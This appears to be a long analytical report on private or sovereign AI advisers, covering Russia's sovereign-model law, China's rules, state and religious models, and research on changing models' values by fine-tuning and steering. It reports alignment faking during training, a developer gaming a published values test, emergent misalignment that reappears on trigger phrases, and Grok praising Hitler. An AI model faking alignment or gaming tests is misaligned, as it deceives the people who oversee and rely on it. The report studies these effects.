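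If fine-tuning can reliably change a model's verdict on any question for which the owner supplies enough examples, the owner of a private adviser could replace any of the common verdicts it chose to. Convergence between capable models would then describe only their values before the owner's fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues themselves fine-tuned a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, raising its agreement from 73% to 91%. If fine-tuning is that reliable in general, the argument from moral truth would offer the families little practical protection, because the minister's adviser could be trained not to state the moral truth even if it had learned it.

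The moral concepts would survive private training, since the adviser needs them to understand people. Many values that the owner never thought to change would survive too. A minister who trains his adviser on a thousand clearances may later ask whether to tell the new tenants that the soil is contaminated. If none of his examples covered a similar question, the answer will probably reflect what the model learned from public text or a public teacher. How often this happens depends on how far the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond its examples. If they spread only a little, the minister may keep hearing objections on matters he did not foresee, where he is most likely to need them.

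## The view that states and communities ought to have advisers with their own values

On this view, states and communities have a right to advisers with their own values, so it is legitimate for them to leave the public models. For example, a government might plan to clear a settlement on land that belongs to a village council under a customary law that few engineers at AI companies have heard of. A public model could object that tenants will lose their homes but miss that nobody has asked the council. A government that wants a different adviser for this reason is seeking an objection that the public model would miss, rather than trying to silence one.

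### The arguments from sovereignty and from variety

Whoever sets an adviser's values gains some influence over everyone who relies on it. A small number of people at companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, set the values of the public models. According to the argument from sovereignty, these people have no authority over the moral advice given to a government, church or culture that did not choose them. Few countries would let a foreign firm appoint their national bioethics committee, even if it appointed wise people, and the argument likewise doesn't depend on the companies having bad values.

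This view depends on public models' values differing from the community's in ways that matter. The difference may be small on everyday dilemmas, although the match that Huang and colleagues found was with Americans and is weak evidence about people elsewhere. The regional differences in Buyl and colleagues' study suggest that the difference is larger on contested political questions. A religious country, for example, would probably object more to the advice its officials get about blasphemy or inheritance than to the advice they get about a difficult colleague.

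The argument from variety is that separate advisers make it less likely that everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose five governments simply follow the advice of one model, which has a 20% chance of overlooking some serious wrong. The chance that all five overlook it is also 20%. If each had its own adviser, just as fallible but with independent errors, the chance would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

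But variety does not make the average government less likely to err. The expected number of governments in error is one in both cases, and variety raises the chance that at least one errs from 20% to 67%. Variety is valuable when governments can learn from each other's mistakes, because at least one will nearly always avoid the error and be able to notice it, but it is dangerous when a single government's mistake can ruin things for everybody.

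Real models' errors are also unlikely to be independent. If half of each model's 20% failure rate comes from a blind spot in text that all five learned from, the chance that all five fail together is about 10%. Variety therefore offers less protection the more a private model inherits from public text and public models.

### Russia's law on sovereign models

Russia has made compliance with moral values a legal condition for official support of large AI models. Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026 creates two privileged categories of large model, "sovereign" and "national", according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions, which take effect on 1 March 2027. The Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must control the developer, and the data centres must be in Russia.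 The model must also have official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

The developer of a sovereign model must be Russian at every stage and able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign open-source components, which appears to let a developer build one from a Chinese or American open-weight model.

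The law's explanatory note lists the aims of technological independence, safety, better administration and economic growth. But the law itself also gives the preservation of traditional values as a reason for state support, as lawyers at Firm.One point out in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026). Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, told Interfax that it was important to give Russian AI "its own color" (*Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026).

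Vladimir Putin made the case for models with national values most directly on 26 November 2026, at a conference held by the state-controlled bank Sber. He called for Russia to digitise more of its archives to train domestic models, calling this a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values", in the translation in TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He said that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users. He also worried that foreigners might press a "button" and stop everything working, a concern about independence that would remain even if every model in the world had Russian values. He had made a cultural complaint in November 2023, when he said that some Western search systems and models ignored or cancelled Russian language and culture, according to Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023).

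Putin also appealed to something like subliminal learning. iDNES.cz's *Zahraniční AI by mohla vnutit Rusům cizí hodnoty, obává se Putin* quotes him as claiming that one language model can pass its preferences to another with a similar architecture. His claim is broader than the evidence supports, because the effect depends largely on both models being built from the same starting model, and models with the same architecture may not be.

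The danger is therefore greatest for a developer that builds on someone else's open-weight model, which the national category seems to allow. This practice may already be common. iDNES.cz, drawing on The Moscow Times, reports that the developers of leading Russian models, including Yandex's Alisa and Sber's GigaChat, have relied on Western and Chinese models in training. Even Rosneft, an oil company close to the Kremlin, called exclusively Russian development and training technically unworkable.

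The Russian magazine Expert defends the policy and describes how it might work. When users asked GigaChat for a picture of Winnie-the-Pooh, it drew Disney's yellow bear, although Russians know the character better from a Soviet cartoon. Expert says the remedy is to train models to give Russian material priority without forgetting the rest, so that Dostoevsky and Tolstoy outweigh foreign writers when someone asks about the meaning of life. This would certainly change a model's cultural references, but the effect on its moral judgments is harder to predict, since a model trained to favor Tolstoy might strongly condemn a minister who evicts the poor.

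The official values leave the same room for disagreement. CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026) quotes the list in presidential decree 809, which includes patriotism, service to the Fatherland, the strong family and collectivism, but also human dignity, rights and freedoms, mercy and justice. An adviser could cite mercy to oppose the clearance or service to the Fatherland to support it. Alexei Borshchov, who designs AI projects for a Russian software business, told CNews that nobody can translate such categories directly into a technical specification, so developers could share only a procedure. The lawyer Dmitry Galantsev feared that subjective criteria would lead to selective enforcement.

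That procedure is not yet final. In August the plan was for several approved laboratories to do the testing. Draft rules reported by TV Rain in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) would instead give the job to a single body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, at federal expense. Developers would disclose their model's architecture and size and let the institute question it without limit. The institute would compare the answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. It would publish its test questions and update them at most once a year.

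Such a test can show how a model responds to an examiner. A developer who has seen the published questions can train the model to answer them well while leaving the rest of its moral disposition almost unchanged. The judging models also have values, and if they are derived from foreign models, the institute may be relying on foreign values to certify that a model's values are Russian.

### China's rules cover the public's models

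Russian firms also run Chinese open-weight models, mainly Qwen and DeepSeek, on their own servers. ČT24 notes in *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* that this may do little to protect Russian values, because China wants its models to respect Chinese values.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued in July 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. The stated aims include values, security and the promotion of the industry. Because the rules apply to content, a provider can satisfy much of them with filters, so compliance alone is poor evidence of what a model learned in training.

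The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese firm's in-house adviser is therefore exempt, although other Chinese laws still apply to the firm. The duty to uphold socialist values applies to the models that ordinary people consult, while organisations with the resources to build their own models are much freer in what they build for themselves.

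### Britain and Canada want independence

British projects are also described as "sovereign", but with hardly any mention of moral values. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme is meant to support British companies, create jobs and strengthen national security, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* covers a broader £1.1 billion plan concerning national control over critical digital resources.

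The programme has given computing time to Cosine, a London company that is building a model called Lumen Sovereign and aimed to have it ready for use by the end of 2026. BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large organisations have signed non-binding agreements to help design it. In Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026), Cosine's chief executive, Alistair Pullen, gave security, dependence on foreign suppliers and cost as the reasons for the project. The suspension of access to US models in June 2026 made dependence on foreign suppliers a more pressing concern. Vodafone Business joined for similar reasons, and Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems* describes a model that can run on networks without an internet connection.

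Lumen may still end up with different values from the public models, even if nobody intends it. Cosine says it will train the model from scratch on datasets it has built itself, so Lumen would not inherit another developer's weights. The company must therefore give it some kind of moral disposition. One of Lumen's priority uses is adversarial testing, in which it attacks a client's computer systems to find their weaknesses. A model that refused anything resembling an attack would be useless for this. The design partners will help set "governance standards", so banks and arms manufacturers may have more say over Lumen's refusals than the British public does.

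In a second British project with much the same purpose, Locai Labs and the cloud company Civo want to "reclaim British digital autonomy" with models trained entirely in the UK, as Raconteur reports in *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal*. Locai objects to foreign developers because their home governments may control them, not because of the developers' own moral views. techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, a guest article promoting Cosine's partner Telefónica Tech, comes closest to a concern with values. It includes control over who "develops and governs AI models" among the things departments should consider, but its argument is about security, accountability and public trust.

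Canada's best-known investment is also in computing capacity. In December 2024 the Department of Finance Canada announced up to C$240 million to help Cohere, a Toronto company that makes language models for businesses, expand its computing power in Canada. The government presented this as support for domestic infrastructure and the Canadian AI industry. A Canadian official who uses a Cohere model gets whatever values Cohere gave it, and those could be very close to the values of an American company's model.

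These programmes are weak evidence that democratic states want to escape the morality of public models. But they do remove an obstacle, because a government that has built a model for security already has the weights and engineers that a later government could use to change the model's values.

### Models for believers

The sovereignty argument is least threatening when religious communities make it, since believers usually choose the adviser for themselves. Magisterium AI, which the private company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers questions about Catholic teaching. It finds relevant passages in a library of Church documents, and a language model writes an answer that cites them. It is meant to be faithful to doctrine, which is a matter of values, but its answers do not carry the Church's teaching authority.

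This method need not change a model's moral disposition. A Catholic official who asks about the clearance may receive an answer that cites a papal text on the right to shelter, and can check the citation. But the underlying model still affects which points the answer stresses and how it applies them to riverfront land, so if a public developer made that model, part of the moral judgement also comes from that developer.

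Gloo, an American technology company that serves churches, aims to shape AI around Christian values. In 2025 it published the Flourishing AI benchmark, which rates models on seven parts of a good life, including character, relationships and faith. A low score gives a Christian buyer some reason to want another adviser. But the score depends on Gloo's idea of flourishing, which other Christians may not share. A model can also score well on questions about faith without giving faith much weight in a decision about housing.

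A state-backed research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University developed Qatar's Fanar, so it belongs to a government more than to a religious body. Its main focus is the Arabic language. *Fanar: An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (2025) describes two models, one trained from scratch on Arabic, English and computer code, and a larger one that continues the training of Google's open-weight Gemma 2. A separate component draws on Islamic sources when a user asks a religious question. The system might not classify a question about the clearance as religious, even if a Muslim official would, and the question could then go to the model built on Google's.

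Language and values are hard to separate in such a case. A model with better Arabic can draw on more of what Arabic speakers have written about right and wrong, so its developers could change its values somewhat without intending to. But many Arabic speakers are not Muslims, and the Muslims among them disagree with one another, so a model that is good at Arabic may not represent the values of any of them.

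### Whose values a state's model carries

The argument from sovereignty appeals to a people's values, but a government orders the model. In Russia, the list of values comes from a presidential decree. According to Vedomosti's *Испытательные лаборатории проверят духовность и нравственность ИИ* (2026), the digital ministry will draw up the criteria with the FSB, the security service, and FSTEC, the agency responsible for technical information security. Citizens have no vote on which answers count as patriotic. Ukraine Crisis Media Center argues in *Sovereign Intelligence* that the law turns AI into an instrument of state ideology and propaganda. The organisation has an obvious interest because the two countries are at war, but Galantsev's worry about selective enforcement, which comes from inside Russia, supports part of the charge.

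Advocates of sovereignty can reply that nobody elected the people who write company specifications either. OpenAI chooses whom to consult about its *Model Spec*, and a Kenyan teacher or a Brazilian judge has no vote on the result. Expert goes further, claiming that American and Chinese models filter their answers through national standards just as Russian ones do, but offers no evidence that the three are equivalent.

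The reply is a good answer to anyone who treats the companies' values as a neutral default, but it is a much weaker defence of a particular government, because a company's lack of a mandate does not give the FSB one. Some governments have a better claim than any company to choose a model's values, because voters can remove them. Such a government could strengthen its claim by asking a citizens' assembly to choose the values and then publishing them. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar with simulated citizens, and no technical barrier prevents a state from using real ones.

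It also matters whether people can decline the adviser. Putin presented the preinstallation of Russian AI apps as giving phone owners an extra choice beyond foreign apps. If the foreign apps stay on the phone, this is a fair description. But the law lets the government reserve some uses for sovereign and national models, and Vedomosti reports that an industry body has named education and public services as the first areas for them. A pupil whose school offers one approved adviser has less choice than before. If every approved model has passed the same test, advisers may also vary less within the country, even as they add to the variety between countries.

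A president's private model raises a different problem from one imposed on schools, because it advises one person who makes decisions for millions rather than advising those millions directly. Rules written for models the public uses may not cover it. Vedomosti notes that Russia plans to test only models whose developers seek the special status. A president could therefore require patriotic advisers for schoolchildren and consult an untested model himself.

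The sovereignty argument does little to support the housing minister. An adviser that reflected his country's values might well tell him to consult the village council, show mercy to the families and compensate both. If he wants a model that leaves out these considerations, he is trying to escape his own people's values as well as a foreign company's.

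## Whether training can change a model's moral judgment without spoiling it

To give the housing minister a useful adviser that never mentions the families, training has to change the model's view of clearances enough to alter its advice, without changing the opinions he was content with or making it worse at planning. Researchers have now changed the values of dozens of models, most of them small open-weight ones. They have found it fairly easy to change a model's values, but much harder to avoid changing other things as well.

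### How far training can move a model

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started with the constitution that the American company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They used an AI model to break it into 329 behaviours that a grader can score separately, such as overstating certainty or helping someone do harm. An answer's reward is a weighted sum of its scores, and whoever trains the model can change the weights to make each behaviour count for more or less.

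Suppose one draft of the clearance plan scores 4 for doing what the minister asked and 0 for warning about harm, while another scores 3 on both. If each behaviour has a weight of 1, the second draft wins by 6 points to 4. If the minister's engineers cut the weight on warnings to 0.2, the first draft wins by 4 points to 3.6. They would then fine-tune the model on the winning drafts.

Gaebler and colleagues tried this on politics. They raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and fine-tuned three open-weight models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, with 12 to 20 billion parameters) on the answers that scored best under the new weighting. The questions covered 25 American political topics, and an AI judge estimated whether liberals or conservatives would like each answer better. All three models moved as intended, even on topics left out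 of training. Gemma and Qwen could match or pass both the most liberal and the most conservative existing models in the comparison.

This result means an owner can use modest models and a public constitution to get roughly any political leaning found in existing models. Those models probably differ less in their politics than people do, so the result is less extreme than it sounds.

Cruder training also works. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One copy learned answers that favoured free markets and low public spending, another learned left-wing answers to the same questions, and a third learned balanced ones. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. An AI judge scored each copy's political lean on other subjects. On average, the right-wing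 copy scored 0.19 to the right of the original model and the left-wing copy 0.17 to the left.

The change looks small on a test that doesn't use an AI judge. On OpinionsQA, a benchmark based on opinion surveys, the original model had a partisan score of +0.05. Right-wing training lowered it to +0.01, and left-wing training raised it to +0.07. In a repeat of the main experiment on the open-weight Gemma 3, the AI judge measured shifts of only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

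The most complete changes come from repeatedly training a model on the same one-sided choice. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions, each offering two actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards each side of six such oppositions. Long before finishing one pass through the training questions, the copies chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out entirely. The copies also came to favour the trained side when they answered in their own words.

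Training by reward can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. It favours answers that earn a high reward, but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y), and the answer earns reward r(y), the best trade-off gives y a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(βr(y)), where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose a model is equally likely to support or oppose a clearance, and the ministry's raters slightly prefer support, so it earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 10, the trained model supports the clearance 73% of the time. With β at 50, it does so more than 99% of the time.

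A model's character can also change while its verdicts stay the same. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models 11 personas, including loving, sarcastic and nonchalant ones. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. A stronger model then acted out the persona, and the team trained the small models to favour its answers over their own. Each small model next wrote about itself and talked to itself in character, and the team trained it further on 12,000 of these transcripts.

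Maiya and colleagues measured the result by letting each model choose which of two traits to display in an answer, such as pedantic or supportive, and having another model guess which it had chosen. They used 25,000 answers to rank about 150 traits. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and 0.87 afterwards, so models from three different companies had taken on much the same character.

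But when a user asked the small Llama model where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions all declined, each in its own style. The minister could pay for this kind of training and get an adviser that still objects to the eviction, but in a more charming tone. The method can also change more than style, since one of the 11 personas was a saboteur that hides harmful advice in answers that look helpful. Still, a ranking of traits is better evidence of how a model talks than of what it would approve.

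A capable model might also try to keep its existing values by behaving as its trainers want during training. Its values would then appear to have changed more than they had.

### Steering a model while it runs

An owner can also steer a model instead of retraining it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to five moral concerns, and measured how much a push along each direction changed 14 models' answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers rose or fell roughly in proportion to the push.

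Post-training lowered this sensitivity in some model families and raised it in others. In the four Qwen pairs, the base model was about two to four times as sensitive as the post-trained one. In the small Llama model, post-training raised the sensitivity from 0.41 to 1.42, and in Mistral from 0.13 to 2.62. A ministry choosing an open-weight model to steer therefore cannot assume that the maker's post-training will make steering harder, since in some families it makes steering easier.

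An owner might want to balance two kinds of moral reasoning instead of just strengthening one concern. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to do this for utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their total consequences, and deontological reasoning, which judges them by duties and rules. They looked for places inside a model where components shared by both kinds of reasoning feed into separate branches. Damping one branch at those places is enough to favour the other.

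For finer control, they found a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d in the model's internal state h. Let a = d − u, and suppose the owner wants a share U of utilitarian reasoning and a share D of deontological reasoning, with U + D = 1. The method makes the smallest change to h that satisfies k(a·h) = log(D/U), where k is a fixed scale. For an even balance, log(D/U) is zero, so the change removes any lean the model had towards either side at that point. For 80% utilitarian reasoning, log(0.2/0.8) is about −1.4, and the change pushes the model away from deontological reasoning.

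Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit with three small, older models. In Llama 2, the measured share of utilitarian reasoning differed from the requested share by about 2 percentage points on average across eleven settings. In Vicuna, it differed by about 5 points on average and by nearly 14 at worst. Written instructions were much less accurate. A prompt asking Llama 2 for 40% utilitarian reasoning produced a measured share of about 10%, and one asking for 60% produced 76%.

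However, this measure only compares how likely the model is to write "utilitarianism" or "deontology" as the next word after "From a". A model could start with the requested word and then reach the verdict it would have reached anyway. The minister cares whether the plan goes ahead, and an adviser could recommend or reject it on either theory.

### Opinions the owner did not order

Graham and colleagues' economics training also changed opinions that had nothing to do with economics. Their right-wing copy moved to the right on criminal justice, the environment, and even everyday matters such as holidays and food, while the left-wing copy moved the other way. Answers to questions with no obvious politics, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. But when asked about physical directions, copies with right-wing training became more likely to choose right over left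 and clockwise over anticlockwise.

Other effects were worse. The team asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", which do not invite an extreme answer. None of the original model's answers were extreme, but 28% were for the copy trained on right-wing economics, and 51% were for a copy trained on 100 conversations in which a conservative, working-class persona talked about country music and other tastes. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the copy trained on left-wing economics argued that real redistribution usually requires the threat or use of violence.

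Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the training answers and applies that person's opinions elsewhere. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the right-wing copy's extremity score also rose on prompts probing for hard-left views, from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score for hard-right views rose only to 0.28. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the safety training that held back extreme answers of any kind.

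Prompting experiments give some support to the idea of an inferred person. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), Yuan, Ma and colleagues told 12 models to endorse or reject a moral value, then gave them the Political Compass Test. Endorsing respect for authority, compared with rejecting it, moved the models' answers an average of 6.8 points towards authoritarianism and 2.9 points towards the economic right, on axes from −10 to 10. Endorsing care moved them 5.8 points towards the economic left. Such values and opinions tend to go together in people, and the models presumably learned this from text. A minister who orders an adviser with more respect for authority may also get one with different views on tax and marriage.

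An owner can also cause these changes by accident. Graham and colleagues trained one copy on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and other workplace matters. The answers treated individual complaints as problems of the system, and the copy moved left by 0.15, about 90% as far as the copy trained on openly left-wing economics. Tone also mattered, as a copy trained on accurate food-safety advice written in the style of a wellness magazine scored lower on correcting users with dangerous delusions, falling from 0.74 to 0.58. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its planning manuals, just to teach it the procedures, could change the model's values without noticing.

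Graham and colleagues partly reduced the damage by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data. The left-wing copy kept about half its shift, and the right-wing copy still showed a clear shift in only two of ten subjects. They also found that they could estimate the damage with little computation by putting five training examples in the original model's prompt and checking which of its other opinions changed. This method usually predicts the direction of the change but underestimates its size, and it misses some subjects altogether.

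Gaebler and colleagues had a better result. When they changed a model's political lean, its willingness to help with harmful requests stayed fairly stable. A plausible reason for the difference, which neither team tested, is that Gaebler's reward scored 89 behaviours at once, so training continued to favour accuracy and caution as the model's politics changed, whereas Graham's 200 economics answers included nothing to keep the model's other opinions stable. Gaebler's adjustments still interfered with each other somewhat, since rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal. The team also warns that trainers cannot control any behaviour missing from the list of criteria, so a ministry would have to list everything it wants to preserve.

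### Training that makes a model harmful in general

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. This finding matters to the minister because training a model on a thousand plans that ignore the interests of the people they affect might make it callous towards everyone, including him.

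Later experiments produced conflicting results about how common the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in OpenAI's GPT-4o, then tested 12 open-weight models with 8 to 671 billion weights, collecting more than a million answers. Only two of the 12 became misaligned consistently when the team repeated the training with different random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. A 2025 study by Dickson, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time in open-weight models, and no reliable effect of size.

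But the effect can be severe when it occurs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model with 70 billion weights on risky financial advice raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model towards honesty reduced the share to between 21% and 24%, which is still far too high for an adviser.

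The type of training data probably explains part of the disagreement, and the length of training another part. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment appeared late, after the model had mostly learned its task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow task just as well but behaved better in general, and found no strong example. Both results could be right if the last bit of progress on the task causes most of the misalignment, since stopping early gives up that progress.

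Early stopping may help a ministry less than it helps a software company. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical answers and found that the narrow skill was harder to separate from general misbehaviour when the training subject was close in meaning to the misbehaviour. A plan that treats families as an obstacle is much closer to cruelty than flawed code is. A ministry that trains a model until it reliably ignores the families might therefore already have made it misbehave more generally.

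Owners have some chance of spotting trouble in advance. Before the narrow training began, Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity on a set of questions to predict which ones it would later answer badly. Repairs are less reassuring. According to the review in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Dubiński and colleagues found that three common remedies reduced misalignment but also made some of it conditional, so that it reappeared in response to particular prompts, including harmless ones. An adviser repaired this way might pass a ministry's tests, then misbehave when an official happened to use a triggering phrase.

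### What the adviser can no longer do

Changing a model's values does little harm to its abilities on the usual tests. All but one of Graham's copies stayed within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The exception, a copy trained on pseudoscientific food advice, lost 16 points. Gaebler and colleagues' models broadly kept their scores for general knowledge and following instructions, although some fell below the originals. Maiya and colleagues report no loss on common benchmarks. Weak steering also does little harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations* found that models kept their general knowledge when the push was at most a fifth the size of their normal internal activity. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, however, saw notable losses in two of their three models at the most deontological settings.

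These tests measure arithmetic, factual knowledge and instruction-following, but not the ability to foresee other people's objections. Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training damages a similar ability. As training went on, their models became worse at answering from the opposing point of view when told to. In most of the failures, the model could no longer identify which of two actions matched that point of view, and only a few failures came from refusal to comply.

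This is a serious problem for an owner who wants an adviser with no sympathy for the families but a good understanding of how they will react. But Dierking and colleagues restored much of the lost ability, while mostly preserving the trained preference, by training the damaged models only on questions about which action expressed which value. Some models that no longer chose the opposing action from a list could also still argue for it in their own words, until further training eroded that ability too. So a careful ministry could probably have both the preference and the understanding, with extra training and tests.

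Nearly all these experiments measure short answers to questionnaires, invented dilemmas or single requests. But a minister and his adviser might discuss a clearance for weeks, while court rulings, the budget and the minister's mood change. Nobody in these studies checked whether a retrained model still leaves out the families on the fortieth exchange, or whether its new values make it miss a legal risk that the original would have raised. A model could score as strongly pro-clearance on a questionnaire and still write much the same plan as before, or score as unchanged and write a worse one.

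### Whether the new values last

A model's values do not drift while its weights stay fixed. But a ministry will want to update its adviser with new laws and cases, and each update is further training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that such training tends to return a model towards its pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity.

Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. Suppose a model has to compress a huge body of pretraining text and a small set of examples that teach values. When new training data take up some of the model's limited capacity, it can save the most bits by continuing to fit the pretraining text well, so it fits the value examples less well. They derive that a model's loss of fit to each dataset is inversely proportional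 to the dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the set of value examples, the model's fit to the examples worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one.

The derivation assumes that the model fits all the data together, but real developers train in stages, so the exact ratio is not a prediction for the ministry. The experimental results are nevertheless in the same direction. Ji and colleagues report that performance on the trained behaviour fell quickly at first and then levelled off near the pretrained behaviour, and that this tendency was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining text. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), they also found that models unlearned the trained behaviour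 more easily than they learned it, and that models with more of the desired training began better but declined faster when later examples favoured the opposite behaviour.

The values a developer added to a public model in post-training are the easiest to remove, but the ministry would add its own values the same way, so they would be just as easy to remove. The model would still have everything it learned in pretraining from novels and newspapers about people losing their homes. The ministry would probably have to repeat its value training and tests after every major update.

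### What happened to Grok

Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known attempt by a rich owner to give a capable model a different outlook. Musk had complained that other chatbots, and early versions of Grok, were too left-wing. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's standing instructions so that it would not avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, and praising Hitler. xAI apologised, removed the offending instructions and blamed them rather than the underlying model.

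Grok 4 came out in the same week. Users soon reported that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said it had not intended this and changed the instructions again. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of the Grok 4 system prompt that lets the model ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a non-partisan one.

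Both failures came from quick, crude attempts to control a model through its prompt, so they are weak evidence of what careful training could do. But the searches for Musk's opinions show a risk for anyone who wants a loyal adviser. If a minister's adviser reads his speeches before it answers, he will hear his own opinions back and may mistake them for independent support.

Grok differed from other public models when tested in 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) asked six models about 107 propositions in Sweden's 2026 election and scored their answers from −2 to +2. Grok's answers had the lowest average correlation with the others', but the correlation was still 0.63, so Grok ranked the propositions in a broadly similar way. On a few propositions it took the opposite side. For example, it scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged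 +0.83. More often it took the same side more strongly, as on imprisoning children, where it scored +1.40 and the other five averaged +0.63.

Some evidence comes from Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia that Grok writes, rather than from questionnaires. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compared articles on members of governments and found that Grokipedia was favourable to most politicians, especially those on the economic right, but less favourable to those with socially liberal views. A few words can be enough to slant an article. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) gives the example of an Ohio governor who signed an abortion ban. Wikipedia reports the signing neutrally, while Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". A private adviser could slant a briefing in the same way, and a minister who had not ordered the slant might never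 notice it.

None of this proves that xAI's changes in 2025 moved Grok to the right. Grok already rated progressive figures lower than any other American model did when Buyl and colleagues queried it in late 2024, and the later studies compare it with its rivals or with Wikipedia, not with earlier versions of itself. xAI also built Grok itself, at enormous expense, so its differences from other models could come from any stage of training.

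*PoliticsBench* (2026) comes a little closer to a consultation because it tests eight models in 20 multi-stage role-played scenarios. On a scale from −100 for the most conservative to +100 for the most liberal, seven models scored between 19 and 39. The study gives two figures for Grok, −22.7 and an average of −7.81, and the average is not statistically distinguishable from zero. No model moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last, so the leanings were fairly stable within a conversation. But Grok's scores varied between scenarios nearly four times as much as those of most other models. If private training had the same effect on the minister's adviser, the minister might get support for one clearance and moral objections to the next.

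## What compute, weights and staff each route requires

xAI could change Grok because it had the weights, a huge computing cluster and engineers who knew how to use both. The housing ministry starts with none of these, but it can still choose among six routes to a private adviser.

Two routes leave the weights with a supplier. The ministry can write standing instructions for a public model, or send examples to a supplier's fine-tuning service, which trains a customised copy and charges for access to it. Two others start from published weights. The ministry's engineers can fine-tune a finished open-weight model, or take a base model, which has only been pretrained, and do all of the post-training themselves. The ministry can also pretrain a new model from scratch, or commission a developer to do any of this work.

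| Route | Access to weights | Computing cost | Staff | Time | Who can afford it | Escape it offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing a public model | None | Usage fees | One person | Hours | Almost anyone | Fewer objections, some different verdicts, few refusals removed |
| Fine-tuning through a supplier's service | None | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | One to three | Days | Almost any firm or ministry | Objections and verdicts, and refusals where the supplier allows it |
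| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | A copy of the finished model | $2,000–20,000 for a run on a very large model, then up to $800,000 a year to operate it | Two to ten | Weeks | Any state, most large firms, many rich people | Refusals, objections and the verdicts it trains for |
| Redoing post-training from a base model | A copy of the base model | $300,000 to a few million dollars | Ten to fifty | Months | Most states and large firms | All three, across more subjects |
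| Pretraining from scratch | Full ownership | About $25 million for a modest model, $0.5–1 billion for a run like Grok 4's | Fifty to several hundred | A year or more | Many states for a modest model, very few buyers for a frontier one | All three, with control over the training text |
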